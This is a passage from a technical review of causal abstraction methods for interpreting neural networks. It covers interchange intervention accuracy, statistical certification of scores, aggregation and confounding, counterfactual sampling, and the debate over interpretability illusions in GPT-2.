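For the position-only account of Gemma, which fit only the start and end of the list, just 24% of all pairs were connected. Inputs chosen because their swaps agreed would be expected to score high, so Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which new inputs would belong to the well-explained group. Swaps within the predicted group had an IIA of 90% when the classifier used position in the list, and 98% when it used features of Gemma's activations.

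A high score within a group can still be trivial. Li and colleagues also looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that represent the language spoken in a city. The IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within one group of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking cities. Within the English group, every swap replaces English with English, so the algorithm predicts no change. The score would be high even if the directions had nothing to do with language. Swaps between languages, which do test the hypothesis, mostly failed.

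Pîslar and colleagues describe a network using different algorithms for different inputs. They trained the small GPT-2 model to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the model represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it represented only their total. Between those layers, no single algorithm fit well. The best-matching partial-sum hypothesis, that the model had added x and y but not yet z, still failed for many swaps.

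Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several algorithms into one high-level model that selects an algorithm according to the input. Inputs that none of the algorithms explains go to a trivial model, which only maps each input to the right answer. Because the trivial model always matches, they report both IIA and **strength**, the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm explains. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single algorithms reached an IIA of 100% on at most half of the inputs. One combination did so on 75% of inputs, and another on 88%.

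When Pîslar and colleagues required an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 80%, every hypothesis covered all 64 inputs, even the hypotheses that covered at most half of the inputs at 100%. An IIA of 80% would therefore not have shown which hypothesis describes the layer best. The combined models are more accurate, but the method assigns inputs to algorithms one by one, so it lists which inputs each algorithm explains without giving a rule for why the network treats them differently.

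### Certifying a score

Any score from a sample of interventions is an estimate. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of trials needed to be within ε of the true score with probability 1 − δ:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

You need 738 trials for the measured score to be within 5 percentage points of the true score with 95% probability. This holds only if you fix the number of trials in advance. Researchers often check results as they come in, and if they stop when the score looks good, they are more likely to stop on a lucky streak.

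Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every trial. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true score, so you can check the results after any trial and decide whether to stop. You can build the sequence by betting. For each possible value m of the true score, you start with an imaginary $1 and bet on every trial that the score is not m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and your chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. You can therefore rule out any value of m for which you reach $20.

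Betting takes fewer trials when the results vary little. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. In each trial, each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and the simplified and full networks agreed in an estimated 99% of trials. Betting certified at least 90% agreement after 64 trials, while a sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,141.

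A researcher looking for failures may want to test suspicious interventions more often, but this would bias an ordinary average. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to results from interventions that the search made more likely. In the digit experiment, this roughly doubled the number of trials needed for certification, to 131, though Asiaee found targeted searches more useful for uncovering failures. Reporting the best of many explanations also requires wider intervals, because the best score is partly luck. A simple correction is to divide the allowed error probability by the number of explanations compared.

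Certification makes a score more reliable only for the kind of intervention tested. When Asiaee swapped each of the 256 units with a probability of 50% instead of 10%, estimated agreement dropped from 99% to 69%, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting scores for both weak and strong interventions.

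## Do conditional dependencies carry over between the levels?

A high-level model implies both what happens when someone sets its variables and which of them carry information about each other. In the equality algorithm, the four inputs are conditionally independent of the answer given $E_1$ and $E_2$, meaning that once you know $E_1$ and $E_2$, the inputs give no more information about the answer. Conditional independences like this carry over to the network if each high-level variable captures everything about its neurons that distant parts of the network can detect, but an exact abstraction can fail to meet that condition.

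### From summaries to neurons

Wentworth has an argument for when independences carry over. It starts with three groups of low-level variables, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, each with a summary $S_i = f_i(X_i)$. The groups are far apart if each summary contains all the information its group has about the other groups. For example, the temperature of one region of a gas may give some information about a distant region, but the exact positions of the first region's particles add nothing more.

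Writing P(X | S) for the probability of X given S, this assumption is:

$$P(X_1,X_2,X_3,S_1,S_2,S_3) = P(S_1,S_2,S_3)\,P(X_1|S_1)\,P(X_2|S_2)\,P(X_3|S_3)$$

Now suppose that $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent given $S_3$:

$$P(S_1,S_2,S_3) = P(S_1|S_3)\,P(S_2|S_3)\,P(S_3)$$

Substitute this into the first equation and pair each group with its own summary. The right side becomes

$$P(X_1,S_1|S_3)\;P(X_2,S_2|S_3)\;P(X_3,S_3)$$

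In the first two factors, you can replace $S_3$ with $X_3$. Knowing $X_3$ gives you $S_3$, and by assumption the rest of $X_3$ reveals nothing about the other groups. Summing over all values of the summaries then leaves

$$P(X_1,X_2,X_3) = P(X_1|X_3)\,P(X_2|X_3)\,P(X_3)$$

so the groups $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_3$, just as their summaries were.

The argument for interventions is similar. Suppose someone sets $X_2$ to x, and this affects distant groups only through the summaries. Writing do(...) for an intervention, we get

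$$P\big(X_1 \mid do(X_2 = x)\big) = P\big(S_1 \mid do(S_2 = f_2(x))\big)\,P(X_1|S_1)$$

The last factor doesn't depend on x. Changing x therefore changes the distribution of $X_1$ if and only if it changes the distribution of $S_1$.

Together, these results imply that if a causal graph correctly describes the summaries, it also correctly describes the groups. Other graphs may fit equally well, such as the same graph with an extra arrow that has no effect. The argument requires a graph without loops, so a system with feedback needs separate variables for each time step. Wentworth assumes that the high-level models people learn have summaries like these, based on having seen many examples rather than on a proof.

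### An exact abstraction with leaky summaries

The equality network shows what happens when summaries leave something out. In this example, the symbols are 0, 1 and 2. The first symbol, a, is drawn at random, and b equals a half the time and is otherwise one of the other two symbols at random. The pair c and d is drawn the same way, independently of a and b. $E_1$ and $E_2$ are then independent fair coin tosses, so knowing $E_2$ alone doesn't help predict the answer.

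If Wentworth's assumption held, $h_3$ and $h_4$ would tell you nothing about y. But they record the gap between c and d, and the gap affects the size of y:

| Gap between c and d | Probability that y = 0 (yes) | y = 0.01 (no) | y = 0.02 (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The probability of a yes is the same in every row, as the algorithm implies, but the exact value of y depends on the gap. The algorithm is still an exact abstraction for these inputs, and swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ or $h_3$ and $h_4$ between any two runs gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Exactness requires y to be above 0 whenever the answer is no, but y can still carry extra information about the inputs.

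### Is anything in a transformer far apart?

Today's language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. If layer 10 computes a summary, layer 30 can still read the material that layer 10 summarized. Two components can therefore be many layers apart without being far apart in Wentworth's sense. A network has no noise like the collisions in a gas, which scramble details before they travel far.

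A second problem is that nearly every component responds to the same text. If two distant neurons both fire more strongly for emphatic words, and you summarize each as on or off, their exact strengths will still be correlated when you know that both are on. In the BERT model that compared two words, the directions that represented the relation between the words also encoded which words they were, so the relation alone was an incomplete summary.

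Researchers can test whether a particular summary is good enough by replacing a group's activations with those from another input that has the same summary value, then checking whether distant activations change. Checking only the output isn't enough, because in the equality network this replacement would change y from 0.01 to 0.02 but leave the answer as "no".

### What merging does to causal arrows

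So far, the question has been whether a high-level independence holds in the network. Problems also arise in the other direction, when a dependence in the network disappears from the high-level model or changes form there.

Merging a variable's values can remove an arrow from the causal graph. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, Y equals X + 2. Merging the two values of X leaves it with only one, so intervening on X can no longer change Y.

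Merging variables can create a causal loop. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes four variables in which $X_1$ influences $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ influences $X_2$. If each influence is a simple copy and we keep only the average of the two X variables and the average of the two Y variables, raising $X_1$ by 2 raises both averages by 1. Raising $X_2$ by 2 raises the X average by 1 but doesn't change the Y average. Raising $Y_2$ by 2 also raises both averages by 1, but now Y is the cause. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that even the direction of causation between the averages depends on which actions are available.

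The same thing happens in a neural network if one high-level variable stands for neurons in layers 1 and 3 and another stands for neurons in layer 2. Each variable can then influence the other, although the network has no loops.

A high-level causal model can legitimately contain loops. Geiger and colleagues turn bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbors, into a looped model whose solutions are the sorted lists. Rubenstein and colleagues study models that replace a process over time with its stationary behavior. If two variables each respond to the other's previous value, a model of the values they settle at has arrows in both directions. Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to such a model until someone restores the time steps.

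A merged variable can also let information past that the original variables blocked. Suppose that in each of two cells, Y is the square of X, and Z is the square root of Y. Within a cell, once you know Y, X tells you nothing more about Z. Now suppose you can measure only totals across both cells:

| X in each cell | Total X | Total Y | Total Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 25 | 7 |

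Total Y is 25 in both cases, so total X still tells you something about total Z. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) studies this problem in biology, where many measurements are sums over many cells. It proves that totals preserve conditional independence in linear systems but generally don't in nonlinear ones. Neural networks are nonlinear, so a total or average over neurons may not block the information that the individual neurons block.

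Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, show that a merged chain like this one needs an extra arrow from the first variable to the last. You can test for this arrow using only the merged variables, by checking whether the first and last are independent given the middle one.

### Confounding that only the totals have

Two variables are confounded if something else influences both, so that the relation you observe between them differs from the effect of changing one on the other. Zhu and colleagues show that merging variables can make the merged variables look confounded even when the low-level model has no confounding.

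In one example, two identical shops sell two products, and the owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose the products cost \$2 and \$10, and each sells 100 units on an average day, with independent and equally large fluctuations. Both owners raise total sales to 220. Owner A reproduces the mix of sales that is usual for days with that total. Owner B leaves the first product alone and advertises the second until the total reaches 220.

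| | Average sales of \$2 product | Average sales of \$10 product | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal days | 100 | 100 | \$1,200 |
| Past days with 220 sales | 110 | 110 | \$1,320 |
| Owner A's intervention | 110 | 110 | \$1,320 |
| Owner B's intervention | 100 | 120 | \$1,400 |

Owner A gets exactly the revenue that past records predict and concludes that an extra sale is worth \$6. Owner B finds that it is worth \$10. Because this disagrees with the records, owner B suspects a hidden factor that affects both sales and revenue, but there isn't one. The results differ because "raise total sales to 220" has no single effect, for the same reason that "raise total cholesterol" doesn't. Zhu and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of intervention can hide real confounding.

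They suggest owner A's method as a default because it makes the intervention agree with the records, as long as nothing confounds the low-level variables. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains why that condition matters. If a total's parts don't affect an outcome but share a hidden cause with it, an intervention that only reproduces the normal pattern of cases will make the total look like a cause of the outcome.

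Interchange interventions avoid this problem. If you pick sources at random among inputs with the right high-level value, the swapped activations are a natural mix, like owner A's. But the rest of the network runs on a separately chosen base input, so the swapped activations are no longer linked to everything else that responded to the source. That link would remain if you looked only at ordinary runs with the right high-level value.

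### The same network on different inputs

In an ordinary neural network, the input determines every activation, so activations can be correlated only because inputs vary. Changing how often each input occurs can change the correlations even if the weights stay the same.

The equality network gives three different results for three ways of choosing inputs of 0 and 1:

| How the inputs vary | Share of yes answers when $E_2 = 1$ | Share of yes answers when $E_2 = 0$ |
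|---|---|---|
| Four independent fair coin tosses | 50% | 50% |
| Four independent tosses that give 1 in 90% of cases | 82% | 18% |
| a and b are fair tosses, and c and d copy them | 100% | 100% |

$E_2$ carries a lot of information about the answer in the second case and none in the first and third. But in all three, flipping $E_2$ while keeping the input fixed flips the answer. The mechanism is the same throughout, and a conditional independence found on one dataset is a property of the network and that dataset together. Wentworth's assumption is also statistical, so summaries that are good enough for one set of inputs may leak information on another. For example, with inputs of 0 and 1, the gap is never larger than 1 and y carries no information beyond the answer, so the leak appears only with a third symbol.

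### Independence that doesn't depend on the odds

A single causal graph covering both the neurons and their summaries would help separate coincidental independences from lasting ones. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows why such a graph generally doesn't exist. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus some noise. Once you know Y, learning X gives you no more information about Z. Once you know X, you can compute Y, so learning Y gives you no more information about Z either. If a graph showed both independences, the standard rules for reading graphs would imply that Z is independent of X and Y, which is false.

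Factored space models replace the graph with a list of independent sources of variation, called factors. Every variable, whether a neuron or a high-level summary, is a function of these factors. The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are **structurally independent** if their histories don't overlap.

In the equality network with independent inputs, the factors are a, b, c and d:

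- $E_1$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the history {a, b}.
- $E_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ have the history {c, d}.
- The answer and y have the history {a, b, c, d}.

$E_1$ and $E_2$ are therefore structurally independent. $E_2$ and the answer happen to be independent when the coin tosses are fair, but they aren't structurally independent, so biasing the tosses makes them dependent.

Conditioning adds to a variable's history any factors that the condition ties to those already in it. Among runs where the answer is yes, $E_1$ must equal $E_2$, so each now has all four inputs as its history. They are no longer independent, because the value of one determines the value of the other.

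The main theorem states that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are independent given that third variable for every choice of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger version. If an independence survives all sufficiently small changes to the probabilities, it is structural and survives large changes too. Their example of a coincidental independence is two fair coins, where the first coin tells you nothing about whether the two differ. (They say that this breaks if the first coin is slightly biased, but it is a bias in the second coin that breaks it.)

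The guarantee applies only if the factors are independent. When c and d copy a and b, the only factors left are a and b, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ have the same history. This is a serious obstacle for language models, since the words of a text are far from independent. You can always treat the whole text as one factor, but then all activations that vary have the same history, and no two of them are structurally independent. Garrabrant and colleagues name neural network interpretability as an application of interest but don't develop it. Anyone who did would first have to find useful factors for text.

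### Finding the variables without a hypothesis

Tests of causal abstraction usually begin with an algorithm that a researcher has proposed. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from the dependencies between neurons instead. They assume that neurons influence each other through a small number of hidden variables, which they also call factors, although these aren't independent sources of variation. Neuron i influences neuron j if some factor k lies between them:

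$$A_{ij} = 1 \iff Q_{ik} = 1 \text{ and } R_{jk} = 1 \text{ for some } k$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron i influences neuron j, $Q_{ik}$ is 1 if neuron i feeds factor k, and $R_{jk}$ is 1 if factor k feeds neuron j. Saulus and colleagues prove that a model containing only the factors is a uniform transformation of the model containing only the neurons, so the two match for every distribution over the low-level model's inputs. In this match, setting one neuron replaces one of the values from which a factor is computed, rather than setting the whole factor.

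The same connections between neurons could come from different sets of factors. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has **anchors**, meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one fed only by it. They prove that this makes the factors' connections unique, apart from the order of the factors. The factors' values remain partly arbitrary, because doubling a factor and halving whatever reads it changes nothing. Other neurons can belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction doesn't allow. In layered networks, every neuron that feeds a factor must come before every neuron the factor feeds, so no loops can form.

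On artificial systems with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when theory predicted a match up to scaling, and 0.63 when all the relationships were nonlinear. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, and looked for three factors among their 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 6 scored 0.55 and divisibility by 3 only 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. Irrelevant concepts, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14.

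These results suggest that the networks check whether a number is even, but give little evidence about how they handle divisibility by 3. The theorems about recovering the factors also rest on assumptions that trained networks don't obviously meet. They require every independence in the data to reflect a missing connection, which Garrabrant and colleagues show is generally impossible when some variables are exact functions of others. They also require the data to include every common cause, but the 96 activations leave out the input digits, which drive the whole first layer. The number of factors must also be specified in advance. Saulus and colleagues leave for future work the test of whether changing a discovered factor changes a network's output as predicted, so for now the correlation of 0.80 with evenness is the same kind of evidence that a probe provides.

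## Does counterfactual behavior carry over?

A conditional dependency describes many runs of a network together, while a counterfactual describes a single run. Two models can predict the same average effect for every intervention but different outcomes in every individual case.

### Same averages, different cases

Suppose half of all patients have a hidden trait U, and there are two models of a drug's effect. In the inert model, patients recover if and only if they have the trait, whether or not they take the drug. In the mixed model, the drug reverses each patient's outcome.

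| Patient | Inert, no drug | Inert, drug | Mixed, no drug | Mixed, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | recovers | recovers | recovers | stays ill |
| Lacks the trait | stays ill | stays ill | stays ill | recovers |

In both models, half of people recover whether everyone takes the drug or nobody does, so even a perfect trial can't distinguish the models. But they differ on what would have happened to someone who stayed ill without the drug if that person had taken it. The drug would have made no difference in the inert model, but it would have cured them in the mixed model.

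*Neural Causal Abstractions* defines such a counterfactual by running the model once for each imagined situation, with the same hidden U every time. Write $Y_0$ for the outcome without the drug and $Y_1$ for the outcome with it, where 1 means recovery. The share of patients whom the drug would cure is

$$P(Y_0=0,\ Y_1=1) = \sum_u P(u)\,\mathbf{1}\big[Y_0(u)=0 \text{ and } Y_1(u)=1\big]$$

This is 0 in the inert model and 1/2 in the mixed one. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition of an exact transformation compares only distributions, so each model counts as an exact transformation of the other.

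### Running the same case twice

In a neural network, the input plays the role of U, so you can rerun the same case with an intervention and see both outcomes. In a 2021 proof, Geiger and colleagues consider only interventions that also set every input. The two models must then agree on each input separately, so an abstraction that is exact in this sense preserves counterfactuals for all the interventions it covers.

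This advantage shrinks if the high-level model leaves out part of the input. If the model omits the wording of a prompt, for example, the effects of wording appear as chance, and the model again needs the hidden U to account for them.

Counterfactuals about sampled text also have to account for randomness. A language model deterministically computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and a separate step then draws one token at random. If you change an activation and draw again, a different token could come from your change or from the new draw. To find out what the original run would have produced with the change, you have to reuse its random draw, and what counts as the same draw depends on how the sampler works.

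Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities of three tokens. One possible sampler assigns each token an interval between 0 and 1, draws a single number, and picks the token whose interval contains it.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Stretch before | Stretch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 50% | 20% | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| green | 30% | 30% | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
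| blue | 20% | 50% | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

If this sampler drew "green", its number was between 0.5 and 0.8. Every number in that range now gives "blue", so "green" would always have become "blue".

Another sampler, Gumbel-max, draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. It adds the logarithm of the token's probability to that number and picks the token with the highest total. If the same random numbers are reused after the intervention, "green" stays "green" with probability 1/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5), or 77%, and otherwise becomes "blue". Each term in the denominator is the larger of a token's probabilities before and after the intervention. The formula is this simple only because the probability of "green" doesn't change. Both samplers match the table's probabilities before and after the intervention, so we can't tell from sampled text, however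 much we have, which counterfactual is right.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses Gumbel-max because this method keeps the original token whenever that token's relative odds have gone up. If the model drew A when A and B had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it still draws A when they change to 0.7 and 0.3. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) starts from an existing text, infers random numbers that could have produced it, and reuses them. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this always makes the observed token more likely than it would be in a fresh draw, as with the rise from 30% to 77% here.

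A high-level model that makes its own random draws therefore needs a rule for pairing them with the network's, and the easiest rule is to use the same draws in both. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares a robot model's original and altered runs under the same random noise, so that differences in the robot's path come from the intervention. For a single token, you can avoid the problem by comparing every token's probability, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. Longer texts are harder because each drawn token becomes input for the next.

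### When all three kinds of question transfer

*Neural Causal Abstractions*, by Xia and Bareinboim, treats questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals separately. A high-level model can match the low-level model on one kind of question but not on the next.

In one example, patients can take two doses of a drug. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and the drug helps only wealthy patients. Among patients who take both doses, 85% recover. If doctors made everyone take both, only 50% would recover. A high-level model with two variables, treatment and recovery, can reproduce every observed frequency and still wrongly predict that 85% would recover if everyone had to take both doses.

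Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model can match the low-level model on all three kinds of question if and only if the low-level model satisfies the abstract invariance condition, or matches some model that does on those questions. They also assume that no causal path leaves a group of merged variables and later returns to it. When there are hidden variables, merged values must have the same downstream effects for each hidden value. In the mixed drug model, "drug" and "no drug" have the same effect on average but opposite effects on every patient, so you can't merge them.

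Total cholesterol fails the condition, but the difference between LDL and HDL satisfies it in Xia and Bareinboim's simplified model of heart disease, where each is either high or low.

When the condition holds, their method builds the high-level model by keeping all the hidden variables with their original probabilities and translating each low-level mechanism into high-level values. Both models use the same random draws, so the draws are paired automatically. In the two-dose example, the new model keeps wealth as a hidden influence on both treatment and recovery, and correctly predicts 50%.

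Without such a construction, agreement on a lower kind of question almost never extends to a higher kind. This matters most to scientists who have only data. With a network, you can check the condition directly, but you have to decide which states to check. The equality network satisfies it in every state that inputs of 0 and 1 produce, but violates it if you set both $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 1. That violation counts against the explanation only if you care about states the network never enters by itself.

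### A swap that works through an unused pathway

Interchange interventions can put a network in such states even though every value they insert comes from a real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that returns its input unchanged:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The unit $h_1$ is called disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and $h_2$ is called dormant because it would affect the output if it weren't always 0. Only $h_3$ carries x to the output. Swapping activations along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally takes the sum $h_1 + h_2$ from the source and keeps the difference $h_1 - h_2$ from the base.

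| Run | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base, with $h_3$ from the source | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base, with $h_1 + h_2$ from the source | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Both swaps make the output 5, and they would work equally well for any pair of inputs, so both directions have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. But swapping $h_1 + h_2$ works by raising $h_2$ to 2, a value no input produces. The sum varies across inputs only because $h_1$ does, and $h_1$ has no effect on the output. Swapping the sum changes the output only because it changes $h_2$, which is the same for every input.

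Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model has to complete sentences that mention two names and then repeat one of them. For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads (components that move information between words) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute very little.

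They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction that carries the signal, once in this MLP and once in the residual stream. They then swapped the activations' components along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The main measure is the percentage by which the swap reduces GPT-2's log-odds preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the two names are equally likely.

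| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the preference for the right answer, while swapping one direction inside it removes almost half of that preference. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, eliminates most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the signal. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in this MLP are disconnected, so DAS has many it can use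 to build misleading directions. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports whole-state swaps beside narrower ones for reference and notes that the narrower swap can have the larger effect.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. They argue that testing directions by removing their disconnected part would also reject good ones. Their example is $h_3$ in the toy network. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5.

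This counterexample doesn't work. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line through that vector, which requires rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling makes the direction pass, with hidden units of 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the direction fail by more. The misleading direction passes as well. In a network with one output, the output depends on only one direction in the hidden units, so every direction leads to the same swap. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is any good, but the test can distinguish between directions in GPT-2, whose MLP outputs 768 numbers.

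Their argument about multiple descriptions is much better. Write p for $h_1 + h_2$ and q for $h_1 - h_2$. The toy network's output is then

$$y = p - q + h_3$$

In ordinary runs all three equal x, so the network computes x − x + x. Described this way, p carries a copy of the input, as $h_3$ does, and replacing p is no stranger than replacing $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. In GPT-2, however, the same description would mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream's. They expect to find misleading directions in almost every MLP between two components that communicate, and they find it implausible that all these MLPs contain copies that cancel out.

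Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4% a clear failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They warn that the log-odds measure can exaggerate, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% reduction. The change here is much larger, because GPT-2 typically favors the right name by 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would bring this down to about 6 to 1. Still, anyone who relied on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction.

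Makelov and colleagues' other experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is weaker evidence because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction trained this way only has to return the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

### What counts as setting a variable?

We can't tell from the toy network's outputs whether swapping $h_1 + h_2$ counts as "setting x to 5". Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, study the same problem for causal models in general. In their example, Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5 but also sets A to 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A too. When he tries something else and gets the result she predicted,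 she declares herself right. She could have defended her claim this way even if B caused A.

They prove that four reasonable rules together always lead to this circularity:

- An action that has the same results as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
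- An action that creates dependencies missing from the model's graph doesn't count as an intervention at all.

Under these rules, every model that fits ordinary observations also passes every experiment. To make a model testable, you have to drop at least one rule. You could, for instance, count only the simplest action that sets a variable, but then you need a measure of simplicity. In one of the paper's examples, a player can move to any of six squares. Three are on the left, and two of those give a reward. A model that predicts a reward two-thirds of the time for going left is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left square at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest left square, which never gives a reward.

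DAS partly resembles Sofia's approach because it selects a direction based on whether swapping it produces the predicted outputs. Testing the direction on new pairs of inputs helps, because by then it is fixed and can fail. But the misleading direction in the toy network never fails, so ruling it out takes a criterion that doesn't depend on the output, such as whether every swap leaves the network in a state similar to those it normally enters.

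### How far swaps push activations

Many swaps don't meet that criterion. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, 1.41 from the center. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates between enough pairs of natural activations will produce a point outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes, where every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others.

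They then tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, even where the resulting behavior was accurate.

Grant and colleagues stress that moving activations outside their natural range is often harmless, since a change that later weights cancel out can't affect the result. They worry about changes that activate a hidden pathway, and they built a small network to illustrate the problem. The network assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to activations from class B makes the network answer A. But for one of the two kinds of B input, the whole sum then comes from a unit that is inactive on every ordinary input of either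 class.

When they move the altered activations back to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the score drops to 0, and they take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway was responsible. I give this check little weight because the activations land exactly halfway between those of the two kinds of A input. No input produces this midpoint, and the network doesn't classify it as A either.

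A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others, even though the latter contexts wouldn't produce C without the intervention.

To reduce such effects, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each altered activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended high-level values. On an artificial task, DAS trained only on outputs left activations at a distance of 0.032 from the natural distribution, and training only on the penalty reduced this to 0.007. Despite this fourfold difference, IIA was 99.7% in one case and 99.9% in the other. Directions that stayed closer to the natural range also tended to work better on classes left out of training. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance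 without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Automatic warnings are hard to calibrate. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, fits a multidimensional bell curve to each component's normal activations and flags any swap that lands more than 2 standard units from the center. But with 768 dimensions, a typical normal activation is already about 28 units away, so this threshold would flag nearly everything unless the library rescales the distance. The library then labels a flagged swap harmful if the swap has a sizable effect on the output, but a successful swap will have such an effect whether or not it uses a hidden pathway.

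### Which counterfactuals an explanation needs

Some swaps produce a hidden state that another input also produces. In the equality network, suppose the base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 1, 1. Replacing the base's $h_3$ and $h_4$ with the source's gives the same hidden state as the input 1, 1, 1, 1, which takes its first pair from the base and its second from the source. An explanation has to predict the results of these swaps correctly, because each prediction also applies to an ordinary input. You can check the prediction by running the network on that input, without any intervention.

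Other swaps combine values that occur separately but never together. In the small network that computes "p and q", one failed swap gave $h_1 = 0.45$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, a pair that no input produces. Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction covers such combinations. An explanation has to cover them if it is meant to show that the network stores p and q in separate places, since separate storage implies that you can replace one and leave the other alone. The failed swap doesn't count against an explanation that is meant to show only that the network's answer depends on p and q in the right way.

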